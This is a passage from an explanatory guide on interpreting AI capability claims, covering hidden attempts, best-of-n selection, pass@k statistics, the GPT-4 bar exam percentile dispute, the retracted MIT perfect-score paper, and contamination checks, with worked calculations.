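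The two teams used different problems, and the Erdős list includes many that few people had ever worked on, so the rise from 2% in January to 9% in October is not good evidence of a trend. Measuring a trend requires giving successive models the same problems under the same rules. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with a fixed set of open problems. According to its *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI runs each model four times on each problem with a fixed token budget, and a mathematician confirms any solution before it counts.

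A fixed set of problems helps, even a small one, because readers know how many there are and would notice if failures were left out. In February OpenAI published its attempts at all ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. It judged that at least five were probably correct. It had also thought its answer to the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. OpenAI staff worked with the models by hand, so "at least five out of ten" reflects the work of both people and models.

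### Choosing among versions of a model

Selection can also happen before anyone outside a company sees the model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that publicly ranks models using votes from people who compare answers from two unnamed models. The site let some companies test many versions in private and publish only the scores they liked, and Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models. Scores depend partly on luck, so the highest of 27 will probably overstate a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good. The researchers showed the effect of luck by entering two identical copies of one model, which received different scores.

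Meta also promoted Llama 4 with the score of an experimental version it had tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower. LMArena, which ran the site, tightened its rules after that episode. It rejected the study's charge of unfairness, saying that any developer could submit more versions. That may be fair to rival companies, but it doesn't help a forecaster, because the best of 27 scores is still likely to be too high.

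Since then, developers have increasingly based their announcements on models that nobody outside the company can use. OpenAI's October results came from an internal model, so mathematicians could examine the proofs but, as TechSpot points out, not the system that produced them. Such a result is good evidence of what a company's best model can do. A forecaster predicting what customers will be able to do should wait for the released version or allow for the possibility that it will be weaker.

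### Giving people the same number of tries

Comparisons with human experts can go wrong in the same way. RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A score of 1 matches a solution by an experienced engineer, and higher scores are possible. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, give these results from the end of 2024:

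| Who | Attempts at each task | Total time | Score | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 1 of 8 hours | 8 hours | 0.66 | $1,500 |
| Experts, best of eight | 8 of 8 hours | 64 hours | 1.27 | $10,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best of 128 | 128 of 30 minutes | 64 hours | 0.61 | $1,300 |
| o1-preview, best of 16 | 16 of 2 hours | 32 hours | 0.60 | $600 |

Claude's score of 0.61 was the best of 128 attempts, while the median expert's 0.66 came from a single attempt. A headline that gave only the two scores could have suggested that Claude had almost caught up. When the experts also kept the best of several attempts, over the same 64 hours in total, they scored more than twice as high as Claude.

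Matching the money instead of the hours gives a different answer. Claude's 128 attempts cost slightly less than one expert's working day and produced nearly the same score. That comparison matters to an employer deciding whom to pay, but someone asking whether the model had an expert's ability should give both sides the same number of tries, or at least the same total time. The length of each attempt also matters. The median expert scored only 0.05 when stopped after two hours, so a developer who chose that limit could have made the models of 2024 look far better than people. Models have improved a great deal since then, and by spring 2025 o4-mini had already passed the median expert on five of the tasks when given 32 hours in total.

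RE-Bench's automatic score identifies the best attempt, but a programmer fixing a real bug has no hidden tests to show which of several repairs is right. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Binksmith and colleagues understood this to be the best of five attempts and therefore refused to count it.

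## Calculating how far a success should move a forecast

Suppose a developer announces that an agent will try a new task, and the agent succeeds on its only attempt. Another developer shows an identical success but ran the agent 100 times to get it. The second success should move a forecast much less, and a short calculation gives the difference.

Before seeing the demonstration, the forecaster lists some possible success rates and decides how likely each one is. For example, the forecaster might consider rates of 1%, 20% and 80%, and give them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 because earlier agents mostly failed at similar tasks. Multiplying each rate by its weight and adding the results gives an average of 14.6%, the forecaster's estimate of the chance that the next attempt will succeed.

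### Updating on one success

After the announced success, the forecaster multiplies the weight on each rate by the chance of that success at that rate, then divides each product by the sum of the products to get the new weights.

| Success rate | Old weight | Chance of the success | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 4% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 41% |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 55% |
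| Total | 1.0 | | 0.146 | 100% |

With the new weights, the average rate is about 52%. One success has more than tripled the forecast, mainly because an agent with a 1% success rate would almost certainly have failed.

The second column of chances changes if the developer made several attempts and needed only one to work. If p is the success rate and the attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

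chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a 1% success rate has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 0.096, of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The chance is 0.893 at a 20% rate and almost 1 at 80%. Multiplying these chances by the old weights gives 0.057, 0.268 and 0.100, which add up to 0.425. Dividing each product by that sum gives new weights of 13%, 63% and 24%, and the forecast becomes 32%. The table gives the same calculation for other kinds of evidence.

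| Evidence | Chance at 1% | Chance at 20% | Chance at 80% | New weights | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One announced attempt, which succeeded | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 4%, 41%, 55% | 52% |
| At least one success in 10 | 0.096 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 13%, 63%, 24% | 32% |
| At least one success in 100 | 0.634 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 49%, 38%, 13% | 18% |
| At least one success in 1, 10 or 100, all equally likely | 0.247 | 0.698 | 0.933 | 33%, 46%, 21% | 26% |
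| Exactly one success in 10 | 0.091 | 0.268 | 0.000004 | 40%, 60%, 0% | 12% |
| Exactly one success in 100 | 0.370 | 0.000000005 | 0.000 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1% |

The figures fall across the first three rows because the likelihood ratio between the 80% and 1% rates drops from 80 for the announced attempt to about 10 for ten attempts and 1.6 for a hundred.

"At least one success in 100" describes a developer who shows one success and doesn't say how the other 99 runs went. A developer who reports that the other 99 failed gives very different evidence. The chance of exactly one success in n runs at success rate p is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. An agent with a 20% rate would typically succeed about 20 times in 100, so its chance of succeeding exactly once is only about five in a billion. Almost all the weight therefore moves to the 1% rate, and the forecast falls from 14.6% to 1%. Even exactly one success in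 ten runs lowers it slightly, to 12%.

If a company has good reason to give its agent's success rate but doesn't, the forecaster should go below 18%, because a company whose agent had succeeded 90 times in 100 would probably advertise it. Staying at 18% would also seem to reward secrecy, since a developer who hid 99 failures would get a higher forecast than the 1% it would get for admitting them.

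### What many attempts can't take away

All three rates in the example are above zero, so the calculation assumes that the agent can do the task at all. To allow for the possibility that it can't, the forecaster could put half the weight on a rate of 0% and halve the other weights, which lowers the starting forecast to 7.3%. Any genuine success rules out the 0% rate, however many attempts it took. After at least one success in 100 attempts, the forecast is again 18%. Even with no limit on the number of attempts, a success would raise the forecast to 14.6%, twice its starting value. Such an existence proof would raise the forecast more for a forecaster who had thought the task almost certainly impossible.

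The starting weights are a matter of judgement. A sceptic who chose 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 would start with a forecast of 3.5%. A success on a single announced attempt would raise that forecast to 29%, but at least one success in 100 attempts would raise it only to 4.7%. Both forecasters should raise their forecasts a lot in the first case and only a little in the second.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler starting point for comparing models, in which every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After c successes in n attempts, the estimate is then (c + 1) / (n + 2), or 67% after one success in one attempt. The starting point has a large effect on an estimate from one run, though very little on one from dozens, and this one gives too high an estimate for a task that earlier agents nearly always failed. The paper also suggests starting from the results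 of an older version of the model. That would suit a project like Anthropic's compiler, where the developer had given the same task to several earlier models.

### Unknown attempt counts and unpublished failures

When nobody outside the company knows how many attempts it made, the forecaster can assign probabilities to several possible numbers. If 1, 10 and 100 attempts are equally likely, the chance that an agent with a 1% success rate succeeds at least once is the average of 0.010, 0.096 and 0.634, or 0.247. Doing the same for the other two rates gives a forecast of 26%.

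A success is more likely to exist if the developer made many attempts, so seeing one raises the probability of 100 attempts from 33% to 58% and lowers the probability of a single attempt from 33% to 11%. The simple average of the three forecasts (52%, 32% and 18%) is 34%, which is too high because it weights the three cases equally.

A similar problem arises when many teams try something and only the successful ones publish. Suppose 20 teams each run the same agent once on the same task, and one team publishes a success. If any other successful team would also have published, the evidence is exactly one success in 20 runs, and the forecast falls to about 4%. If other successful teams might not have published, the evidence is closer to at least one success in 20 runs, which gives a forecast of about 28%.

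If each team built its own agent and the 20 success rates are independent, the forecaster learns nothing about the winner from the other 19 agents' failures. The forecast for the winner is then 52%, the same as if its team had been the only one to try. Real teams fall somewhere in between, because many use the same few models with different scaffolds. The more the losing agents had in common with the winner, the more their failures should lower the winner's forecast.

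### Estimating a success rate from repeated runs

If a developer publishes the results of repeated runs, forecasters can estimate pass@k directly. The standard formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. If c of n runs on a task succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

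C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in two of ten runs and we want to estimate pass@5, the probability that at least one of five runs succeeds. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of these contain only failures. The other 196 contain at least one success, so the estimate is 196 / 252, or 78%.

A shortcut is to substitute the observed 20% for p in 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which gives 67%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut gives too low a result on average. Underestimating p lowers the result by more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it. The correct formula is unbiased, but it works only when k is no larger than n.

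The matching formula for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds in three of five runs. Only two runs failed, so any three must include a success, and the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten possible sets of three consists entirely of successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 10%. Five runs give only a rough estimate for a single task. If the true success rate were 60%, pass@3 would be 94% and pass^3 22%.

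Averaging over tasks makes the estimates steadier. Hamdi and colleagues tested agents on 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend and move. Claude Opus 5 in a simple scaffold scored 96.5% on pass@3 and 77.1% on pass^3. An experimental setup in which one agent wrote the code and another tested it scored 97.6% on pass@3 and 88.8% on pass^3. A video of one success from each setup would not have shown this improvement.

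The formulas can also mislead when no run succeeds, because they give an estimate of 0% even though the agent may still succeed occasionally. A common upper limit is the success rate at which N failures in a row would have a 5% chance of happening, or 1 − 0.05^(1/N). *Exact Mixed-Locality Encodings for Resource-Constrained QAOA* (2026), a quantum computing paper that uses this limit for a result of its own, puts it at 22% for 12 failures and 9.5% for 30. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation, known as the rule of three. Doctors have long needed this rule for side effects that nobody has yet seen, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned against concluding that such a risk is zero.

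With the starting weights above, ten straight failures would lower the forecast from 14.6% to about 2%, not to zero.

### How much luck adds to the best score

Choosing the best of many scores also exaggerates a model's ability, though usually by less. Every benchmark score includes some luck, and its standard error is the typical size of that luck. If a developer tests several equally good versions of a model and their scores follow a bell curve, the best score will on average exceed the true one by about 1.5 standard errors for 10 versions, 2 for 27 and 2.5 for 100.

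If a model solves 24% of a benchmark's 500 equally difficult tasks, its score has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. The best of ten runs should therefore score about 2.9 points above the model's true success rate. Bjarnason and colleagues found a similar gain of 2.5 points in one agent's best run. The excess should be slightly smaller on real tasks, because tasks that an agent always or never solves add no variation between runs.

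Choosing the best of 100 versions instead of the best of 10 adds only about one standard error to the overstatement. A developer who publishes the best of 100 scores on this benchmark would overstate the model's result by about 5 points. On a single task, 100 attempts have a much larger effect, because they give an agent that fails 99% of the time a 63% chance of at least one perfect success. A forecaster should therefore worry much more about hidden attempts behind a video of one task than behind a score on a large benchmark.

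If the versions really differ in quality, the winner is probably one of the better ones, and only part of its lead is luck. The developer can run the winner again to find out how much is luck, and publish the new score.

### The same task and the next one

The calculations so far concern one task. A success is weaker evidence that the agent can do other tasks, because an agent's success rate can vary widely from task to task. Thinkingbox, the set of 507 business tasks built by Li and colleagues, shows this variation clearly because each model tried every task 20 times.

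| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

If GPT-6 Astra had a 58.3% chance of success on every task, and its attempts were independent, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only 0.002% of tasks. Its actual pass^20 is 46.9%, more than 20,000 times as high. The model's success rate on most tasks is far from the 58.3% average, because it solved 378 of the 507 tasks either every time or never.

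Kimi-K3 has nearly the same average but is much less predictable. It solved four-fifths of the tasks on some attempts and not others. Kimi-K3 is the better choice when a program can check the work and failed attempts do no harm, because it solved 94% of the tasks at least once. GPT-6 Astra is safer for refunds and bookings, where every attempt has consequences. Retrying helps it much less, since it failed 29% of the tasks on all 20 attempts.

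A success by GPT-6 Astra is strong evidence that it can repeat that task, but much weaker evidence that it can do a different one. If we pick one of its successful runs at random and then pick another of its runs on the same task, the counts in the table imply that the second run will be a success at least 88% of the time. For Kimi-K3, the counts guarantee only 63%. On a different task picked at random, both models would succeed a little under 60% of the time.

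Li and colleagues calculate pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts still raises the score. Pass^20 can therefore be higher than the share of tasks that a model solved every time. For Qwen3.8-27B, pass^20 is 10.9%, but the model solved only 38 tasks, or 7.5%, on all 20 attempts. A randomly chosen success by that model has about a 14% chance of coming from one of those 38 tasks. Using pass^20 in place of the 7.5% would give 21%.

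The kind of task also matters. Grok-4.3 solved 44% of the retail tasks but less than 2% of those in IT support at an online bank. A company that saw it correctly change a customer's order would have learned almost nothing about whether it could manage employees' access to software.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* gives an example of how to account for differences in task difficulty. An agent succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. If it succeeds once on a random task, the task is probably one of the easier ones, and the chance of a second success on it is 54%. The chance of success on a new random task is still 35%. Running the agent again on the same task makes the estimate for that task more precise, but the forecaster still can't tell from those runs whether the developer chose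 an easy task to begin with.

A forecaster rarely knows the mix of tasks in advance, so a success on a surprising task should also raise expectations for similar ones. The size of the increase depends on what the tasks have in common. An agent that has published one breathing-exercise app can probably publish another, but a banking app would need security checks and payments, which the first run didn't test.

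### How success grows with more attempts

Differences between tasks also determine how much an agent gains from extra attempts. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and counted how many problems they solved at least once. The models are now old, but few experiments have used so many attempts. The last column of the table gives what the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ would predict if every problem were equally hard.

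| Model and test | Solved with one attempt | Attempts allowed | Solved at least once | Prediction if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software repairs | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | almost 100% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | almost 100% |

Extra attempts helped a great deal, but much less than the formula predicts from the average success rate. For many of the models, each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar number of solved problems, and Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve fitted most of the results. One clear exception was that none of the eight Pythia models they tried solved a single programming-contest problem in 10,000 attempts.

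These figures apply only when someone can recognise a correct answer. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each mathematics problem instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when Brown and colleagues chose one answer per problem without knowing the solution, by majority vote or with a model that scored the answers, the accuracy of the best method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

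The smooth curve was puzzling because the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls quickly as attempts are added. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. An agent that solves a problem half the time will fail nine times in a row in about 0.2% of cases. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this rapid fall on each mathematics problem in Brown and colleagues' data, but the share of all problems left unsolved fell much more slowly.

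The spread of difficulty explains the difference. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. After k attempts at each problem, the average share left unsolved is 1 / (k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. The model soon solves the easy problems, leaving only those it hardly ever solves. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the number of problems with a success rate near p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ for very small p, the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to 1/kᵇ. With an even spread, b is 1, and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. If more of the problems are very hard and b is 0.5, the same improvement takes a hundred times as many attempts.

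A forecaster can use this when a developer reports that a success took thousands of attempts. The task was probably one of the hardest in the range, where the agent almost never succeeds, even if its average success rate across all tasks is high.

Researchers have since tried to predict the results of thousands of attempts from a small number. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, showed that extending a fitted curve is unreliable, partly because the curve may change shape beyond the observed attempts. They instead assumed that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, and estimated its shape from the counts of successes and failures. They also made more of their attempts on the hardest problems. Their method predicted the results of 10,000 real attempts per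 problem more accurately than earlier methods did.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, found a limit to all such predictions. In Brown and colleagues' data for Llama-3-70B on mathematics, the results of only 16 attempts at each problem would have been compatible with anything from 0.003% to 7.6% of problems remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The full data put the share at 3.1%. Testing more problems wouldn't have narrowed the range, but 64 attempts at each would have narrowed it to between 3.1% and 3.2%.

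The beta distribution also failed badly in one of the four cases. On a set of school mathematics problems, it predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the best estimate was about 0.2%. The model solved every problem but one in more than a fifth of its attempts, and solved the remaining one in only 13 of 10,000. A smooth curve fitted to the easy problems gave almost no weight to such an exception. On the other three sets, the prediction was between 6% and 43% too high.

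If a company reports 16 failures on a difficult task and then a success after 1,000 attempts, the model need not have improved in between.

### Common errors in these calculations

*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that misuse the pass@k formula by counting the automatic tests on one piece of code as separate attempts. Suppose an agent writes one program that passes four of its ten tests. The program doesn't work, but putting n = 10 and c = 4 into the formula gives a pass@5 of 97.6%. In simulated data, this mistake produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98 where the correct ones were between 0 and 0.12. In the paper's small trial on five real software repairs, the agent's code passed 80% of the tests on average but completed only one repair.

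Forecasters also tend to treat attempts as independent when they aren't. If the same broken login page stops an agent 100 times, those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to 100. Attempts are also dependent when an agent reads the record of its earlier failures and corrects its mistakes, which gives its tenth attempt a better chance than its first. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such agents from their method. For these agents, it makes more sense to count the whole series as one attempt with a larger budget.

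A forecaster can easily count the same success twice when a company, a newspaper and a researcher all write about it. In the example at the start of this section, counting the announced success once gives a forecast of 52%, and counting it again raises the forecast to 70% without any new evidence. The forecaster also counts the success twice if they chose the starting weights after hearing about it.

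Finally, all these formulas assume that the published success is genuine. If a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, an agent that can't do the task still has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, of getting at least one answer accepted in 100 attempts. An accepted answer from those attempts therefore wouldn't establish that the task is possible.

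## Reading exam-score claims

Hidden attempts matter less for a 200-question exam than for a video of a single task, because luck mostly evens out over so many questions. The harder problem is interpreting the score. Examiners write exams for people and report the results on a human scale, such as a pass mark or a percentile (the percentage of test-takers who scored lower). Employers and licensing boards then use the score to predict how well someone will do a job, even though the exam doesn't test most of the job.

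Exam scores help predict how well people will do a job because someone with one of the abilities it requires tends to have the others. Someone who can answer 200 questions on contracts and criminal law has usually spent three years at law school, and can probably also interview a client and notice that a document is missing. A model may have the legal knowledge and lack the other abilities. Suppose the pass rate on the bar exam is 90% for people who would make competent lawyers and 30% for people who wouldn't. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If nearly every new model passes, whether or not it could do a lawyer's job, the ratio for models is close to 1, and a pass is almost no evidence that a model can do the job.

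### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. Half the marks on the Uniform Bar Exam come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from eight pieces of writing. OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400, while ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported 297. Both are well above the pass mark, which is 270 in most states that use the exam and an unusually high 273 in Arizona.

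OpenAI cited no source for "top 10%", and the examiners don't publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a likely origin in a draft paper by the researchers who had run the simulated exam. According to a footnote in the draft, GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam. That matches a chart for the February 2019 Illinois exam. But most people who take the exam in February had already failed it in July, and they score much lower than other candidates. Martínez compared the same GPT-4 score with other groups.

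| Group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The figures for first-timers are estimates. Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 287.6, and worked out the spread of total scores from New York's pass rate. On that curve, 31% of first-timers score below 270 and fail, and 62% score below GPT-4. So out of every 100 first-timers, 69 pass, and 31 of those 69, or 45%, score below GPT-4. The 48% in the paper's abstract is its figure for a score of 300, and its results section gives 45%.

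A forecaster who wants to know whether GPT-4 could compete with practising lawyers should use the last row. The 15th percentile on the essays is probably the most relevant figure in the table, because writing is closer to a lawyer's daily work than multiple choice is.

GPT-4's bar exam score is one of the least certain exam results because of how the researchers graded the essays. They did the first grading themselves, knowing that GPT-4 had written the answers. They didn't report using an official marking guide, and compared the essays with sample "good" answers from Maryland that had no published marks. Independent lawyers who graded some of the essays blind gave marks at least as high, but apparently had no official guide either. If the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time test-takers on the essays.

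VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. The disagreement is about GPT-4's percentile. GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, so it would have failed only if its essay grades were far too high.

*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) objects that the original study presented only GPT-4's best performances. But Martínez's results suggest that luck made little difference on the multiple-choice half. He ran the questions 50 times, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, compared with 75.7% over the original 18 runs.

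The prompt made much more difference. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples and detailed instructions. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time test-takers on multiple choice, so a developer could gain more than 20 percentile points by choosing the better prompt.

### The perfect score at MIT

In June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 had achieved a perfect score on questions from MIT's degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They had collected 4,550 questions from coursework and exams, and tested the model on 288 that didn't involve images. GPT-4 got 90% with a simple prompt. The researchers then retried the questions it had got wrong. The total rose to 93% when they added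 solved examples to the prompt, 95% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, 97% when they had the model criticise its own answers, and 100% when they told it to answer as various experts.

GPT-4 also graded the answers by comparing each one with the official solution. The program kept trying new prompts until GPT-4 accepted an answer or the prompts ran out. The perfect score was therefore the best of many attempts, selected using the answer key. The code, reprinted in 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!* (2023), allowed up to 15 graded answers per question, five for each of three expert roles. About 16% of the test was multiple choice. Someone guessing at random among four options would pick the right one at least once in 15 tries about 99% of the time.

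Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, exposed the problems. In *What follows is a critical analysis*, they describe finding the paper on the morning of June 16, as it was going viral, and realising within two hours that the data was suspect. According to 新智元, they found that about 4% of the test questions couldn't be answered from the information given or weren't questions at all, which made a genuine score of 100% impossible. Some of the solved examples in the prompts were nearly identical to the question, so GPT-4 could copy the answer. The code for the simplest prompt also swapped two inputs, so the prompt presented the exam question as the model's identity and an expert's name as the question to answer.

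The students reran the test with a simple prompt and no solved examples. Of the first 96 answers that they and outside volunteers graded, about 58% were correct and 32% were wrong. These figures were provisional, but 58% is far below the reported 90%.

On June 24, three MIT professors listed as authors on the paper said in a statement, quoted by Wccftech (2023), that their co-author Iddo Drori had posted it without the consent of many co-authors and despite knowing of problems that needed correcting. They ended, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." Drori withdrew the paper the same day. The withdrawal notice mentions only a lack of permission to release the data and a model trained on it. The abstract is still online with its perfect score, and a reader who finds it there won't learn about the grading.

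The students had shown that the paper's method was unsound, but not how well GPT-4 would do in a fair test. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) gives a better idea. Its researchers tried eight kinds of prompt on questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. GPT-4 answered 65.8% of the questions correctly on average. For 85.1% of the questions, at least one of the prompts produced a correct answer. A student without the answer key couldn't tell which of the eight answers to hand in, so 65.8% is the better guide to that student's likely score.

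By August 2026 an MIT committee had concluded that AI could produce credible solutions to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum" (MIT, 2026). This is a judgement, not a measured score, and a credible solution may still be wrong. Even so, anyone who took the failure of the 2023 paper as a sign that AI was nowhere near doing MIT coursework would have been badly surprised three years later.

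### Testing for contamination

A high score means less if the model saw the questions in training. The simplest check is to use questions written after the training data was collected. The economist Caplan gave GPT-4 the exam for a course he had never taught before, as described in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, so there was no earlier version for the model to memorise. GPT-4 got the highest score in the class. This is good evidence against memorised answers, though it comes from a single exam.

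GPT-4's bar exam result is harder to judge. The model took the July 2022 exam, and most of its training data was from before September 2021. But *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* points out that outsiders can't verify the claim of no contamination. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, argues that we should assume GPT-4 had seen every earlier bar exam question and its answer. Human candidates practise on past papers too, so this would be a serious problem only if the July 2022 exam reused old questions.

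A forecaster comparing a model's scores on an old exam and a new one has to allow for luck and differences in difficulty. Suppose the model gets 90% on 200 old questions and 80% on 200 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 10. With only 20 questions in each exam, the standard error would be about 11 points, and luck could easily explain the same gap. The new exam may also be harder. If human scores fell by 6 points between the two exams, contamination could explain only about 4 points of the model's drop.

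Rewording the old questions keeps their difficulty about the same. Testers change the names and numbers or reorder the options, then check whether the model still answers correctly. Some answers will change by chance, but about as many should go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. If 30 right answers become wrong and only 5 wrong ones become right, the model was probably relying on the original wording.

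Neither test catches a model that has learned a standard method from hundreds of similar questions. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), graders marked answers by OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o alongside more than 100 student submissions, without knowing which were which. The newer o1-preview consistently did better than GPT-4o, but its answers suggested that it might be drawing on memorised material. The paper leaves open whether it would do as well on unsolved research problems. If the forecast is about routine work, a standard method may be all the model needs.

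### Do exam scores predict performance in use?

The best direct test so far is a medical trial that Bean, Payne and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache, and asked them to name conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever that person would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

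| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| AI-simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The people without an assigned chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one, and they were better at naming a relevant condition. The simulated patients did much better than the real ones, so a developer who tested only with simulations would have missed the problem.

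The researchers also gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people, but their scores were very poor predictors of how well people would do with their help. In several cases, a model got more than 80% on the exam questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

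The models did much worse in conversation. They mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, partly because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. People then had to choose from the models' suggestions, only about a third of which were correct, and they often failed to choose the correct one. Neither problem shows up in an exam, because the question contains all the necessary facts and the examiner reads the model's answer directly.

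The trial was limited to models from 2024, ten scenarios, and people who were imagining an illness. A newer chatbot that asks better follow-up questions might avoid much of the loss, although Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether higher exam scores will bring better results with real users. The trial also didn't test how a model would do with a complete set of notes from a doctor, where the 94.9% is the more relevant figure.

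*MentalHospital* (July 2026) compared 12 models with 8 experts and 14 trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations, and found that the models had more trouble with interviewing than with reasoning. On five objective measures of clinical skill, the trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37. These gaps may not apply to the strongest general models. The experts also got higher ratings for interviewing (4.25 against 3.72 for the best model), but the best models got higher ratings than the experts for diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and choice of treatment (3.48 against 2.96). An exam that tested only diagnosis and treatment would therefore have favoured the models.

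### Exam scores and real progress

Exam scores have been more useful for comparing one generation of models with the next, and they showed real progress even though the "top 10%" claim was wrong. Martínez's corrected percentiles still show a large improvement on the bar exam, from the 2nd percentile of first-timers for GPT-3.5 to the 62nd for GPT-4. On a training exam for plastic surgeons, *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) reports a rise from 51% to 78% of questions answered correctly. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), the score rose from 20.5 to 24 out of 40 points, though the graders knew which answers were GPT-4's.

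Percentiles can exaggerate progress. The surgeons' scores were close together, so a gain of 27 percentage points took the model from the 3rd percentile to the 97th. The share of questions answered correctly is a steadier measure, but it can no longer show improvement once it gets close to 100%, as it already has on medical licensing exams.

The choice of exam matters too. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points higher than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, 40 points higher on the law school admission test, and no higher on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. The bar exam, which got most of the publicity, showed the largest gain of any exam OpenAI reported.

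### Checks before an exam score moves a forecast

- Find the raw score and the prompt. If the developers tried several prompts and published only the best result, expect ordinary users to do worse.
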